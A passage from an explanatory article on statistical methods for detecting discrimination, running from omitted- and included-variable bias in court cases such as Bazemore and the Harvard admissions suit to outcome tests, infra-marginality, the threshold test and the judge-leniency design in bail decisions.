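In practice, nearly every regression lacks a relevant variable, and courts have to decide how to treat the results. The leading case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), concerned pay and intentional discrimination, but the formula is the same with salary in place of D.

The North Carolina Agricultural Extension Service, which advised farmers and households, had separate white and Black branches until August 1965 and paid its Black employees less. The workers' experts compared employees with the same education, job title and years of service, and found that Black employees earned $331 a year less than white employees in 1974 and $395 less in 1975. By 1981, the gap was smaller and not statistically significant. The appeals court rejected the analysis because it did not include "all measurable variables thought to have an effect on salary level."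 The court was particularly concerned that pay increases varied by county.

All nine justices joined the part of Justice Brennan's opinion that reversed this ruling. Brennan wrote that leaving out variables will normally "affect the analysis' probativeness, not its admissibility." A judge may therefore give an incomplete regression less weight but should usually consider it. Plaintiffs need to show only that discrimination is more likely than not, and a regression that covers the major factors can help them do so. Brennan added in a footnote that some regressions may be "so incomplete as to be inadmissible as irrelevant," but the Court did not say how incomplete a regression must be to be excluded.

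The opinion's reasoning about county differences follows the formula. Counties affected pay, so the first term was not zero. But the government had evidence that Black employees were not concentrated in the counties that contributed little. Brennan wrote that without such an imbalance, it was hard to see how county funding could explain a racial gap. The government also identified 29 Black employees who earned less than white colleagues in the same county whose positions and length of service were comparable or lower.

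Job performance was a more serious omission. An official of the Extension Service had named it as one of four factors that determined salary, and the workers' regressions included only the other three. However, the employer's expert found a gap of $384 for 1975 with a similar model, and adding performance rankings increased it to $475. That version lacked a fifth of the data, and the expert could not explain the increase, so the $475 estimate deserves little confidence. Still, the employer had the rankings and did not show that they accounted for the gap. The Court thought the workers had a strong case but left the final decision to the appeals court.

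Later courts have generally followed *Bazemore*, according to the National Academies. In *Sobel v. Yeshiva University* (1988), the Second Circuit required an employer that objects to a missing variable to show that including it would weaken the disparity. That rule seems reasonable, since anyone can name a factor that might matter and the employer usually holds the data. But courts have sometimes excluded regressions entirely. In 2005, the Fourth Circuit upheld the exclusion of one that did not compare similarly situated workers, and in 2017 a Virginia federal court excluded a report that did not control for specific job classifications. Both terms in the formula are likely to be large when pay differs by job and the groups hold different jobs.

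### Correspondence experiments

Another way to deal with omitted variables is to make sure that they don't differ between groups. In a correspondence experiment, researchers send employers fictitious applications, randomly assign each one a distinctively white or distinctively Black name, and record which applications get a reply. Random assignment makes education, experience and everything else on the résumé the same for both sets of names, apart from chance differences that shrink as the number of applications grows. In the formula, δ is zero on average for every feature of the application other than the name, including features that nobody recorded.

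*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022) reports one of the largest such experiments, which Bommasani and colleagues used for comparison. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs to 108 of the largest US companies, with up to 1,000 applications per company. Employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names 2.1 percentage points less often than those with distinctively white names. The gap varied widely between companies, and the fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Male and female names received similar treatment on average, partly because some companies favored men and others favored women.

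Because the researchers sent so many applications to each company, they could also test companies individually. After correcting for multiple testing, they concluded that 23 companies discriminated against Black applicants. The other 85 may also have discriminated, since a test based on even several hundred applications can fail to detect a gap of one or two percentage points.

These results are much stronger evidence of unequal treatment than a regression on hiring records, because differences in qualifications can't explain them. They cover only employers' first replies, not interviews, offers or pay. They also measure reactions to a name, which may suggest social class as well as race. Researchers have also used paired résumés to audit language models.

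Randomly assigning names removes omitted-variable bias, but it also prevents these experiments from detecting the effect of a neutral rule. Such a rule produces a gap only when X, the information the employer sees, is distributed differently in the two groups. Random assignment removes that difference, so even a rule irrelevant to the job produces no gap. If researchers had sent Duke Power applications with randomly assigned names, and the company had applied its diploma requirement to all of them, it would have rejected the same share of Black and white applicants, even though real Black and white workers had diplomas at different rates.

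## Control variables that hide discrimination

An analyst studying hiring records can hide the effect of a diploma rule by controlling for whether applicants have a diploma. Ian Ayres, a law professor at Yale, calls this mistake included-variable bias, or error caused by controlling for something that is not a legitimate ground for the decision. Adding controls, the usual remedy for omitted-variable bias, can introduce this error.

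### The diploma in *Griggs*

Jung and colleagues quote Ayres's argument about *Griggs*. A test of whether Duke Power was less likely to hire Black applicants than white ones could control for whether each applicant had finished high school. This would probably shrink the racial gap in hiring, but it wouldn't clear the company, because the case was about whether the diploma requirement itself shut Black workers out.

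The supplement to *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, a newer version of this research by Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, formalizes the point with a small model. Half the workers are Black and half are white. Half have diplomas, and being Black has a negative correlation, ρ, with having a diploma. Experience is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and is unrelated to race or schooling. The company promotes only workers with diplomas, each with a probability equal to their experience.

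If ρ is −0.4, 70 percent of white workers and 30 percent of Black workers have diplomas. Average experience is 0.5, so the company promotes 35 percent of the white workers and 15 percent of the Black workers. A regression that controls for experience and the diploma gives a racial gap of zero. A regression that controls only for experience gives a gap of ρ/2, or −0.20, the full 20-point difference in promotion rates.

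The omitted-variable formula gives the same number. Having a diploma raises the chance of promotion by 0.5 on average, and the share of workers with diplomas is 0.4 lower among Black workers, so the product is −0.20. In the bank example, this product was an error, and controlling for payment history corrected it. Here it is the effect of the diploma rule, so controlling for diplomas removes the whole disparity from the results. The promotion records can't show which situation applies, because that depends on whether the factor is related to the job.

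The regression with the diploma correctly shows that, in this model, Duke Power treated Black and white workers with the same experience and schooling alike, so there was no disparate treatment. Analysts looking for disparate treatment often control for every variable on record, an approach sometimes called a "kitchen sink" regression. It is a poor test for disparate impact because it takes as given whatever criteria the employer chose.

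Ayres found a less obvious case in Los Angeles. According to Hutchins, in *Ayres uncovers hidden bias in racial stats*, the police department gave analysts a year of traffic stop records, and their regressions controlled for the officer's age, sex, complaints and commendations. Ayres and a coauthor took these variables out. Black drivers had been 51 percent more likely than white drivers to be asked for a search, and this rose to 76 percent. For Hispanic drivers the figure rose from 4 percent, which was not statistically significant, to 16 percent, which was. (The article seems to list the later search and arrest figures in reverse order, and this reading is the one that fits its description.)

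Suppose officers with many complaints against them search more drivers of every race, and the department assigns more of these officers to Black neighborhoods. Black drivers then face more searches for a reason unrelated to how they drive or what they carry. Controlling for complaints removes that part of the disparity. This control is sensible for testing whether individual officers treat Black and white drivers differently, but not for measuring how the department's practices affect Black drivers.

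### Redlining and ZIP codes

Controlling for the wrong variable can also hide redlining. A bank might refuse everyone in one neighborhood and approve 80 percent of applicants from everywhere else. If 60 percent of minority applicants and 10 percent of white applicants live in the refused neighborhood, the bank approves 32 percent of minority applicants and 72 percent of white applicants. But a regression that controls for neighborhood gives a gap of zero, because the bank approves nobody inside the neighborhood and the same share of each group outside it. If the bank drew the boundary to avoid minority borrowers, neighborhood is its means of discriminating, and controlling for neighborhood hides the discrimination.

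Jung and colleagues give voice pitch as an example of a proxy for sex, and nobody would control for it in a study of hiring. ZIP code is a harder case. Because of segregation, it predicts race fairly well, but it may also help a lender judge real risk, for example if house prices in the area are falling and a foreclosed home would not cover the debt. If an analyst leaves ZIP code out of the regression, she counts the bank's response to that risk as discrimination. If she includes it, her estimate leaves out any disparity caused by the bank's use of ZIP code, whether or not that use was justified.

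### Capping the coefficient

Ayres proposed a compromise, which is to include the doubtful variable but limit its coefficient to a level that someone can justify. The omitted-variable formula shows what this does. Let p be the variable's effect on decisions in an ordinary regression, p* the largest effect that its legitimate content could support, and δ the difference between the groups on that variable, given the other controls. If b is the group gap in the ordinary regression, then

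capped gap = b + (p − p*) · δ.

Only the part of the effect beyond the cap counts toward the disparity.

In the redlining example, b is 0, p is −0.80 and δ is 0.50. Suppose repayment records would justify an approval rate 10 points lower in that neighborhood. The capped gap is then (−0.80 + 0.10) × 0.50 = −0.35, or 35 points. If the bank's expert persuades the court that a rate 40 points lower would be reasonable, the gap falls to 20 points. A cap of zero is the same as dropping the variable and leaves the full gap of 40 points.

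Ayres's own example was "no doc" car loans, which lenders make without full paperwork from the borrower. These loans cost more to originate and may be highly correlated with race. Ayres suggested asking financial experts how much extra the loans cost, and allowing a generous amount. According to Hutchins, the effect in the uncapped analysis was more than three times a reasonable estimate of the added cost.

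A cap works reasonably well there because an outsider can estimate the cost of paperwork in dollars, which is possible for few other variables. Jung and colleagues think specific caps are difficult to choose and defend in practice, and the problem gets worse with several doubtful variables. The caps can't be set one at a time, because the weight a ZIP code deserves depends on what else the lender knows. If income and credit history already capture most of the risk, the ZIP code adds little.

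### A dispute over kidneys

Ayres also applied his argument to kidney transplants and drew a sharp reply from Robert Bornholz and the economist James Heckman. The organization that allocates donated kidneys in the United States gave priority to patients whose antigens matched the donor's, because a mismatch makes rejection more likely. This favored white patients, partly because Black people made up 34 percent of patients with end-stage kidney disease but a much smaller share of donors. Ayres argued that drugs that suppress the immune system had made partial matches much less important, and he wanted to leave the degree of matching out of the test for disparity.

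In *Measuring Disparate Impacts and Extending Disparate Impact Doctrine to Organ Transplantation*, Bornholz and Heckman (2004) replied that Ayres's test discards kidney matching, a variable with a sound biological basis. They argued that anti-rejection drugs are an alternative to good matching but not equivalent to it, because a well-matched kidney tends to last longer and require less medication. They concluded that the test measures disparity but not disparate impact as the Supreme Court meant it, because the test has no counterpart to business necessity.

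This disagreement is partly medical. If partial matches barely improve outcomes, controlling for them is like controlling for the diploma, but if they add years of life, leaving them out produces omitted-variable bias. Ayres also argued that Black patients' claims to a fair share outweighed the small improvement in outcomes from matching, which no medical study can settle. He accepted priority for perfect matches and objected only to priority for partial ones. So matching is another factor that deserves some weight but may have received too much.

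Bornholz and Heckman's own standard suggests a way to avoid choosing controls. They would rank patients by the expected benefit of a transplant and check whether the last Black patient and the last white patient to receive a kidney stood to gain equally. Matching would then count exactly as much as it adds to the expected benefit.

### Risk-adjusted regression

Jongbin Jung, Sam Corbett-Davies, Ravi Shroff and Sharad Goel developed this idea into a general test. They use everything on record to estimate risk, which is the chance of the outcome that matters, such as a default or a hidden weapon. They then compare how the groups fare at the same estimated risk.

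Let D be 1 if the decision maker acts, for example by searching someone, and let Y(1) be the outcome that would follow if she did. A person's risk is

R = P(Y(1) = 1 | X, G),

where X is the recorded information and G is the group. Nobody knows what a search would have found on a person whom the police did not search. So the analyst fits a model to the people who were searched,

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, X, G),

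and uses it to predict the risk of everyone. This works if people with the same X and G had the same average risk whether or not the police searched them, an assumption that statisticians call ignorability.

The next step is a regression of decisions on group and risk, with no other controls:

log [ P(D = 1 | G, R) / (1 − P(D = 1 | G, R)) ] = θ_G + h(R).

The left side is the log of the odds of a search. The function h describes how those odds change with risk, and θ_G is the difference between group G and a reference group, whose θ is set to zero. If θ_G is 0.7, members of group G have about twice the odds of a search as equally risky members of the reference group, because e^0.7 is about 2. The analyst has to choose the shape of h. A straight line suits a decision maker who responds gradually to risk. If she searches everyone above some threshold and almost nobody below it, the analyst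 does better to sort people into narrow bands of risk and give each band its own constant.

θ_G approximates the difference in log-odds between one group and the other at each level of risk, averaged over the distribution of risk in the whole population.

The last step is a sensitivity analysis, which tests how far an unrecorded factor could change the result.

The analyst can now include ZIP code without capping its coefficient, because it affects the comparison only as far as it helps predict the outcome. Suppose living in a certain area raises the chance of default from 5 to 6 percent. The analyst then compares its residents with people elsewhere whose chance is also 6 percent, and if the bank still refuses the area's residents more often, the excess remains in the estimate.

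### Why group membership enters the first step

Including race or sex in the risk estimates used to test for discrimination can make those estimates more accurate. Jung and colleagues point out that women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records. Suppose 30 percent of men and 20 percent of women with a certain record would reoffend. If the group has equal numbers of men and women, a model that ignores sex assigns everyone in it a risk of 25 percent. A judge who knows the true figures will detain fewer of the women, and an analyst who relies on the model will wrongly conclude that the judge favors them.

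Including group membership in the model can also correct for records that mean different things for different groups. If officers write down "suspicious bulge" more readily when the pedestrian is Black, the phrase will be a weaker sign of a weapon for Black pedestrians, and a flexible model that includes race can account for this.

Risk-adjusted regression tests for unjustified impact, and finding none does not rule out disparate treatment. An employer who marks down every woman because women perform slightly worse on average is treating individuals differently because of their sex, which Title VII forbids even if the average is right. Such an employer may still look neutral in a risk-adjusted regression that includes sex.

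### Police frisks in New York

Jung and colleagues used this method to study frisks in New York, with data on 2.2 million stops. The law allows a frisk only to protect the officer from weapons, so its purpose is unusually clear, and officers record whether they found a weapon. For each stop, a standard form gave the time and place, the person's age, sex and race, the suspected crime, and the reasons for the stop.

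The researchers trained their risk model on the frisks among about a million stops from 2008 and 2009. They then used it to predict the risk for all 1.2 million stops from 2010 and 2011, whether or not a frisk took place, and measured the disparities among those stops.

Officers frisked 44 percent of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57 percent of the Black pedestrians and 58 percent of the Hispanic pedestrians. The table shows the odds of a frisk relative to the odds for white pedestrians, with different adjustments.

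| Adjustment | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| All recorded factors | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk only | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk, police precinct and type of location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Ordinary controls remove most of the disparity, partly because they include "furtive movements," which officers recorded at different rates for different races but which did little to predict whether someone had a weapon. The researchers had already excluded hair and eye color as obvious proxies for race, so the bias did not depend on a careless choice of variables.

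Adjusting for risk makes the disparity larger than it was with no adjustment. The model estimated that 2.7 percent of the white pedestrians had a weapon, against 1.5 percent of the Black pedestrians and 1.7 percent of the Hispanic pedestrians. If officers had frisked people according to risk, they would have frisked white pedestrians at the highest rate.

The researchers adjusted for location because a police department might have reasons to frisk more freely in some areas, such as deterring crime in a high-crime neighborhood. The adjustment accounts for some of the disparity for Hispanic people and none of the disparity for Black people. It also partly brings back the original problem, because precinct is correlated with race and only partly related to any such reasons.

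They also tested the method on simulated data in which race did not influence frisks. The true risk-adjusted odds ratios were still 1.6 for Black pedestrians and 1.7 for Hispanic pedestrians, because the simulated officers, like the real ones, relied on factors that were poorly related to whether someone had a weapon. The ordinary regression found almost no disparity, while the risk-adjusted estimates were close to the true values. This gives only limited support to the estimates from real data, because the simulated records included every important factor.

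A federal court had ruled in 2013, in *Floyd v. City of New York*, that the police made these stops with racial animus. The plaintiffs used regressions with ordinary controls, which suited their claim of intentional discrimination. Because the 1.2 gap remains after every recorded control, it is better evidence of unequal treatment than the 2.0 gap. The 2.0 gap more accurately measures how much of the burden on minority pedestrians had no basis in the risk of a weapon.

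### How far to trust the New York estimates

The estimated disparity depends on the risk model being about equally accurate for each group. Gaebler and Goel fitted a similar model to New York stops from a slightly different period and found that it modestly overstated the risk for white people. Such an error inflates the disparity, because it matches white pedestrians with Black pedestrians who are slightly more likely to be armed. This probably matters little in New York, because officers hardly responded to risk and frisked even the people with the lowest estimated risk more than 40 percent of the time. In their later supplement, Jung and colleagues repeated the analysis without race in the risk model and still found that Black and Hispanic pedestrians were frisked far more often than white pedestrians with similar risk.

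The supplement has another sensitivity analysis besides the one with an unseen factor that triples the odds. It limits the average error in the risk estimates, allows only errors consistent with the share of frisks that found a weapon in each group, and searches for the largest and smallest disparities still possible. When the researchers divided the city's 76 precincts into three sets by the racial mix of the people stopped, the result was less secure than for the city as a whole. In the precincts where at least 97 percent of the people stopped were not white, an average error of 0.7 percentage points could reverse the disparity. That error is large relative to the average risk of 1.7 percent, but the researchers had seen one of about that size in a simulation of severe omissions.

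The frisk estimates also leave out any bias in whom the police stopped. The lower average risk among stopped minority pedestrians is weak evidence of such bias, because average risk can differ between groups even when police apply the same standard to everyone. This is known as the problem of infra-marginality.

A single measure of disparity can also hide differences across risk levels. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic pedestrians more often than equally low-risk Black pedestrians, but the reverse was true at high risk. Which group fared worse overall therefore depends on how the analyst weights the risk levels, and Jung and colleagues know of no court that has said how to choose the weights. Both groups fared worse than white pedestrians under any weighting, because officers frisked them more often at every risk level.

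The method is harder to use where less is known about outcomes. New York's officers frisked more than half the people they stopped, so researchers could train the model on a broad range of cases. A company that hires 2 percent of its applicants sees the work of only that unusual group and has to estimate how the rest would have performed. The estimate may be very wrong if interviewers relied on impressions they didn't write down.

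It also needs a goal that people agree on and can measure. Even for frisks, treating every weapon found as equally important is a simplification, because finding one near a school may matter more than finding one elsewhere. For a bank, repayment is a reasonable goal, though perhaps not the only one. A university that wants scholars, athletes, musicians and future senators has no single outcome to predict, so its critics and defenders again argue about which variables to control for.

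### The personal rating at Harvard

The best-known argument of this kind arose in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. The plaintiff, a group opposed to racial preferences, sued in 2014, claiming among other things that Harvard intentionally held Asian American applicants to a higher standard than white applicants. This was a claim of disparate treatment, but the experts still had to decide whether to control for a variable that might itself result from discrimination.

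Harvard's admissions officers gave each applicant academic, extracurricular, athletic and personal ratings. For the personal rating, they judged traits such as integrity, courage and kindness from essays, interviews and letters from teachers and counselors. On average, Asian American applicants had better academic ratings than white applicants but worse personal ratings. Among applicants in the top tenth academically, about 22 percent of Asian Americans received one of the two best personal ratings, compared with about 30 percent of white applicants.

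Peter Arcidiacono, a Duke University economist who testified for the plaintiff, left the personal rating out of his main model. He argued that race had influenced the rating, which would make it one way Harvard discriminated. David Card, a University of California, Berkeley economist who testified for Harvard, included it. He argued that the rating reflected real information from essays and letters that the other variables did not capture.

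By the omitted-variable formula, leaving out the rating changes the estimated gap by γδ, where γ is the rating's effect on admission and δ is the difference in ratings between otherwise similar applicants. Card and Arcidiacono could agree on the size of that term, but Card considered it an error and Arcidiacono considered it part of the discrimination. Both could be partly right if bias explains some of the difference in ratings and the content of the files explains the rest. In that case, a model that includes the rating understates the discrimination, and a model that omits it overstates the discrimination.

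They disagreed about other choices as well.

| | Arcidiacono | Card |
|---|---|---|
| Personal rating | Left out | Included |
| Recruited athletes, children of alumni or staff, and applicants on the dean's list | Left out | Included |
| Six years of admissions | Analyzed together | Analyzed year by year, then averaged |
| Parents' occupations | Left out | Included |

Arcidiacono illustrated his result with an Asian American man who was not from a poor family and had a 25 percent chance of admission. If he had been white with the same record, his chance would have been about 35 percent. Card found an average effect of less than a tenth of a percentage point, which was not statistically significant. Removing only the personal rating from Card's model produced a statistically significant penalty of about a third of a percentage point.

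These results are closer than they look. Going from a 25 to a 35 percent chance of admission multiplies the odds by about 1.6. For an applicant with a 1 percent chance, the same multiple adds only about 0.6 of a percentage point, and most people who apply to Harvard have very little chance. The penalty averaged about one percentage point across all the applicants in Arcidiacono's model, which is still a lot when Harvard admitted only about one in twenty of them. In a later article with Josh Kinsler and Tyler Ransom, Arcidiacono estimated that these Asian American applicants would have been admitted at a 19 percent higher rate without the penalty. Adding the personal rating to the model reduced the penalty by less than half.

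The personal rating explains only part of the difference between the two experts' results. Some of the rest comes from the special categories, which made up less than 5 percent of applicants but about 30 percent of those admitted. Card included them, arguing that all applicants competed for the same places and that it made no sense to drop so many of the successful ones. Arcidiacono excluded them, arguing that Harvard judged them differently and that the plaintiff had not alleged discrimination among them. His choice seems better for testing whether ordinary Asian American applicants faced a penalty, while Card's seems better for assessing how Harvard's whole system treated Asian Americans, because fair treatment of recruited athletes can't excuse a penalty on ordinary applicants.

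Judge Allison Burroughs ruled for Harvard in September 2019 after a bench trial. She accepted that Asian American applicants received lower personal ratings than the other information about them would predict, and that Harvard had not fully explained why. She considered models with and without the rating, but generally preferred Card's other modeling choices. She found the remaining effect too small and uncertain to prove intentional discrimination, particularly as the plaintiff had produced no application file showing bias against an Asian American applicant. She thought letters from teachers and counselors might explain some of the difference in ratings. If the teachers discriminated in those letters, the effect on Harvard's ratings would be what Bohren and colleagues call systemic discrimination. That would be a reason not to blame the admissions officers, but it would not make the rating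 a fair measure of character.

The First Circuit upheld the decision in November 2020. Appeals courts do not retry the facts, so the judges asked only whether Burroughs had clearly erred. They held that she could reasonably rely on models that included the personal rating, since a correlation between race and the rating did not prove that race had influenced the rating. They also thought that the effect was small even without the rating. Their ruling did not establish that Card had the right model.

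In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard without having to choose between the two regressions. The university openly gave some applicants an advantage for their race, and the Court held that this was unlawful, partly because the policy's goals could not be measured and it had no end point. The majority cited a finding that Harvard's use of race had reduced the number of Asian Americans it admitted by 11.1 percent. That figure compares Harvard's admissions with a system that ignores race, whereas Arcidiacono and Card disagreed about whether Asian American applicants faced a penalty relative to white applicants.

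A university that no longer considers race can still rate applicants' personalities, so the same dispute could come up again. An experiment would help more than further regressions on old admissions records, which would probably not resolve it. Trained readers would rate the same files with the names and other signs of ethnicity changed at random. If the ratings changed as well, the personality rating would be a bad control. If they didn't, teachers' letters could still be biased, because a teacher who underrates a student's warmth does so before any reader opens the file.

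## Judging selection by how the selected later perform

An outcome test compares how well the selected members of each group later perform. For example, a bank can compare the groups' repayment rates, and a police department can compare how often searches of each group found something. Gary Becker, who defined discrimination as the use of unequal cutoffs, proposed testing for it this way. The test does not require reconstructing what the selector knew about each applicant.

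### Becker's outcome test

For a bank, the argument runs as follows.

1. The bank wants its loans repaid, and it estimates each applicant's chance of repaying from whatever it knows.
2. It lends to members of group g whose estimated chance is at least t_g. If it discriminates against group 2, t₂ is higher than t₁.
3. The estimates are right on average, so people with an estimated chance of 80 percent repay about 80 percent of the time.
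4. Raising the cutoff for group 2 removes its least reliable borrowers, so the remaining ones repay more often.
5. Borrowers from group 2 will therefore repay more often than borrowers from group 1 if the bank discriminates against them, and equally often if it doesn't.

The test compares the repayment rates of accepted applicants in two groups, P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = 1) and P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = 2), where Y is repayment, D is the decision and G is the applicant's group. As Jung and colleagues describe it, Becker expected a fair bank to have equal repayment rates across groups even if minority applicants were less creditworthy on average. Such a bank would reject more minority applicants but hold those it accepted to the same standard. The test would avoid the omitted-variable problem because a researcher would not need to know an applicant's payment history if its effect showed up in the repayments.

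The inference reverses when people are selected for a burden, such as a police search. If searches of one group find contraband less often than searches of another, officers seem to be searching the first group on weaker evidence.

The weak point is the move from step 4 to step 5. Step 4 compares group 2 with itself under a lower cutoff, but step 5 compares group 2 with group 1, whose members may differ in other ways.

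Step 3 can fail too. A bank that underestimates every member of group 2 by 10 percentage points and then applies one cutoff to its estimates in effect requires 10 points more from that group. The outcome test gives the same result whether the cause is this mistake or deliberate prejudice. The distinction matters in a case about intent, but much less in one about disparate impact.

### Graham's version

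Paul Graham, a co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, made a similar argument for a general audience in *A Way to Detect Bias* (2015). He emphasized that outsiders could run the test without knowing anything about the applicant pool. Organizations usually guard their data on applicants, but the public can often find out whom they selected.

Graham's test requires at least a random sample of the people selected, a measure of their later performance, and groups of applicants with roughly the same distribution of ability. He added that the bias under investigation must not distort the performance measure, and that the selector must look for the same things in everyone. The test wouldn't work, for example, on an employer who hired men for their ability and women for their appearance.

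Becker's argument lacks the condition about equal ability, which closes the gap between steps 4 and 5. If the two groups of applicants have the same distribution of ability, the selected members of group 1 show how group 2 would have performed under group 1's cutoff. But then unequal selection rates are already enough to show that the cutoffs are unequal. Graham's version is therefore useful mainly when applicant data are missing, which is also when the condition is hardest to check. For example, if only women with strong companies ask for money, their companies will outperform men's even at a firm that applies the same standard to everyone.

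Graham's example was the venture capital firm First Round Capital, which had reported that its portfolio companies with female founders outperformed the others by 63 percent. Graham took this as unintended evidence that the firm was biased against women. In a note, he included Paul Buchheit's objection that the firm had left out Uber, its most successful investment. Graham agreed that a study of startup returns shouldn't exclude outliers, since investors are trying to find them. One very successful company could outweigh the rest of the portfolio, so the 63 percent figure is poor evidence about the firm's standards.

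### The weakest person selected

The statistician Chris Stucchio defended Graham's idea but thought Graham was wrong to compare average performance. A biased selector treats people near the cutoff differently, but the average also depends on people far above it.

Stucchio borrowed a counterexample to Graham's test from a Hacker News commenter. A scholarship goes to everyone with at least an 80 percent chance of graduating. These chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent in group A and from 10 to 90 percent in group B. The winners from group A have chances between 80 and 100 percent, so 90 percent of them graduate. Those from group B have chances between 80 and 90 percent, so 85 percent graduate. Graham's test would indicate bias against group A, although everyone faced the same cutoff.

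The error gets worse if the committee requires candidates from group B to have an 85 percent chance of graduating. Group B's winners then graduate 87.5 percent of the time, still less than the other group's 90 percent, so the outcome test indicates bias against the group that the committee favors.

Stucchio proposed comparing the weakest selected member of each group instead. In the original example, both would have a chance of about 80 percent, whatever the spread above them. The analyst doesn't need to know the cutoff, but has to assume that both groups have enough members just above it. Let h(x) be the smallest share of either group's selected members that could lie within a distance x of the cutoff. If the two minimums differ by t, and the analyst has N_A and N_B selected people, the p-value is at most

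(1 − h(t/2))^N_A + (1 − h(t/2))^N_B.

Suppose h(x) = x and the minimums are 1.13 and 1.27, so t/2 is 0.07. With 20 people in one group and 50 in the other, the limit on the p-value is 0.93²⁰ + 0.93⁵⁰, or 0.26, which is no evidence of bias. With 80 and 200 people, the limit is 0.003.

Sample sizes matter because a larger group is more likely to include someone close to the cutoff. If scores are spread evenly over the 20 points above the cutoff, the lowest of 10 people will be 1.8 points above it on average, and the lowest of 200 only 0.1 points above. Simply comparing minimums would therefore make the selector look biased against the smaller group.

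A minimum also depends on one person, who may have had bad luck or got in by mistake. Stucchio acknowledged that the test can't handle noisy measurements and probably wouldn't help with venture capital. Nearly every investor has backed some companies that failed completely, so the minimum return is likely to be zero for both male and female founders. Loans have the same problem. A bank's cutoff applies to the chance of repayment, but the records show only whether each borrower repaid, and the worst result in any sizable group is a default.

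### Infra-marginality

Jung and colleagues give a starker counterexample, in which nobody is near the cutoff. Loan officers approve everyone with at least a 90 percent chance of repaying. White applicants have either a 95 or a 50 percent chance, Black applicants have either a 99 or a 50 percent chance, and the officers can easily tell these types apart.

Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply, half of each type. The bank lends to 500 white applicants, of whom about 475 repay, and to 500 Black applicants, of whom about 495 repay. An outcome test would suggest that the bank accepts only exceptionally reliable Black borrowers. The gap in repayment rates would be statistically significant (z = 3.7), and more data would make this wrong conclusion look more certain.

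This is the problem of infra-marginality. A marginal borrower only just meets the bank's cutoff, while infra-marginal borrowers clear it comfortably. The cutoff determines which borrowers are marginal, but the repayment rate is an average over everyone the bank accepts.

Comparing the weakest borrowers in each group wouldn't help in this example either, even if an analyst could see their true chances of repaying. Those chances are 95 percent in one group and 99 percent in the other, and any cutoff above 50 percent and no higher than 95 would lead to the same loans. The bank could require 60 percent from white applicants and 95 from Black applicants, or the reverse, and its records would be identical.

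One early defense of outcome tests assumed that people respond to the threat of a search. In a model that Knowles, Persico and Todd published in 2001, drivers weigh the benefits of carrying contraband against the risk of getting caught. If police find one type of driver especially worth searching, they search that type more, and those drivers carry contraband less often. In equilibrium, everyone who might be searched has the same chance of carrying contraband. That chance equals the police's cutoff for searching, so the average driver searched is as likely to have contraband as the marginal one. Engel and Tillyer objected in 2008 that the model requires every driver to know exactly how likely a search is.

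### The threshold test

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, tried to estimate the cutoffs directly. In their opening hypothetical example, police search 71 percent of the "red" drivers they stop and 64 percent of the "blue" drivers. They find contraband on 39 percent of the red drivers they search and 44 percent of the blue drivers. Red drivers appear to face discrimination, since police search them more often but find contraband on a smaller share of those searched.

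The figures fit two opposite explanations. Officers might search red drivers with at least a 30 percent chance of carrying contraband but blue drivers only if the chance is at least 35 percent, which discriminates against red drivers. But if blue drivers' chances vary more, the same rates can arise with a cutoff of 30 percent for red drivers and 25 percent for blue drivers, which discriminates against blue drivers. Officers then search a smaller share of blue drivers because many are obviously innocent, and find contraband more often when they do search because others are obviously guilty.

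Such a difference in spread could easily happen. Simoiu and colleagues suggest that innocent members of a minority might act nervously because they expect unfair treatment, which would make them harder to distinguish from people with something to hide.

The threshold test adds assumptions until only one explanation fits well. For each stop, the model works in three steps.

1. The officer sees a driver whose chance of carrying contraband is p. Within each race and police department, p follows a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 that a mean and a measure of spread can describe.
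2. The officer searches if p is at least t, the department's cutoff for drivers of that race.
3. A search finds contraband with probability p.

Each combination of race and department therefore has three unknowns (the mean, the spread and the cutoff), but the records provide only two numbers, the search rate and the success rate. Simoiu and colleagues therefore assume that the mean and the spread each combine one effect for the driver's race with another for the department. With 100 departments and three racial groups, this reduces the unknowns from 900 to 504, fewer than the 600 rates in the records. The cutoffs can still differ between races in every department.

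The researchers applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest police departments in North Carolina. It indicated that officers searched Black and Hispanic drivers on weaker evidence than white drivers. They also concluded that infra-marginality had made the ordinary outcome test misleading in some real cases.

The method needs only counts of stops, searches and finds, not a list of what officers saw. But its estimates depend partly on the form of the model. If racial groups differ in one city but not in another, that difference may show up in the estimates as a difference in cutoffs. Jung and colleagues, two of whom helped to develop the test, warn that the data alone don't determine its estimates. They also think it is too technical for many of the people who would need to use it.

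### Strict and lenient judges

Another approach is to identify people who were at the margin. It works when several decision makers handle similar cases and some are stricter than others. David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang used it in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (2018) to study judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial.

Suppose a court assigns cases to two judges more or less at random, so each sees the same mix of defendants. The hypothetical figures below cover 100 white and 100 Black defendants per judge.

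| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Strict judge releases | 60 | 50 |
| Rearrested, of those | 9 (15%) | 9 (18%) |
| Lenient judge releases | 70 | 60 |
| Rearrested, of those | 12 (17%) | 11 (18%) |
| Additional releases by the lenient judge | 10 | 10 |
| Additional rearrests | 3 (30%) | 2 (20%) |

The ten additional people in each group are the ones the judges disagree about, so they are close to the cutoff. Among them, the white defendants have a 30 percent chance of rearrest and the Black defendants only 20 percent, which means that Black defendants have to be safer to be released. The ordinary outcome test suggests instead that both judges are slightly easier on Black defendants, because the Black defendants they release are rearrested more often than the white defendants they release.

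Arnold, Dobbie and Yang compared marginal defendants in Miami and Philadelphia, and concluded that the judges were biased against Black defendants.

The calculation assumes that the lenient judge would release everyone whom the strict judge releases. If one judge worries about drugs and the other about violence, each would release some people the other would not, and the calculated rearrest rate for the additional releases is a poor measure of any cutoff. The calculation also assumes that the judges affect rearrests only by deciding whom to release. Because the result comes from small differences between large numbers, estimating it well takes many cases.

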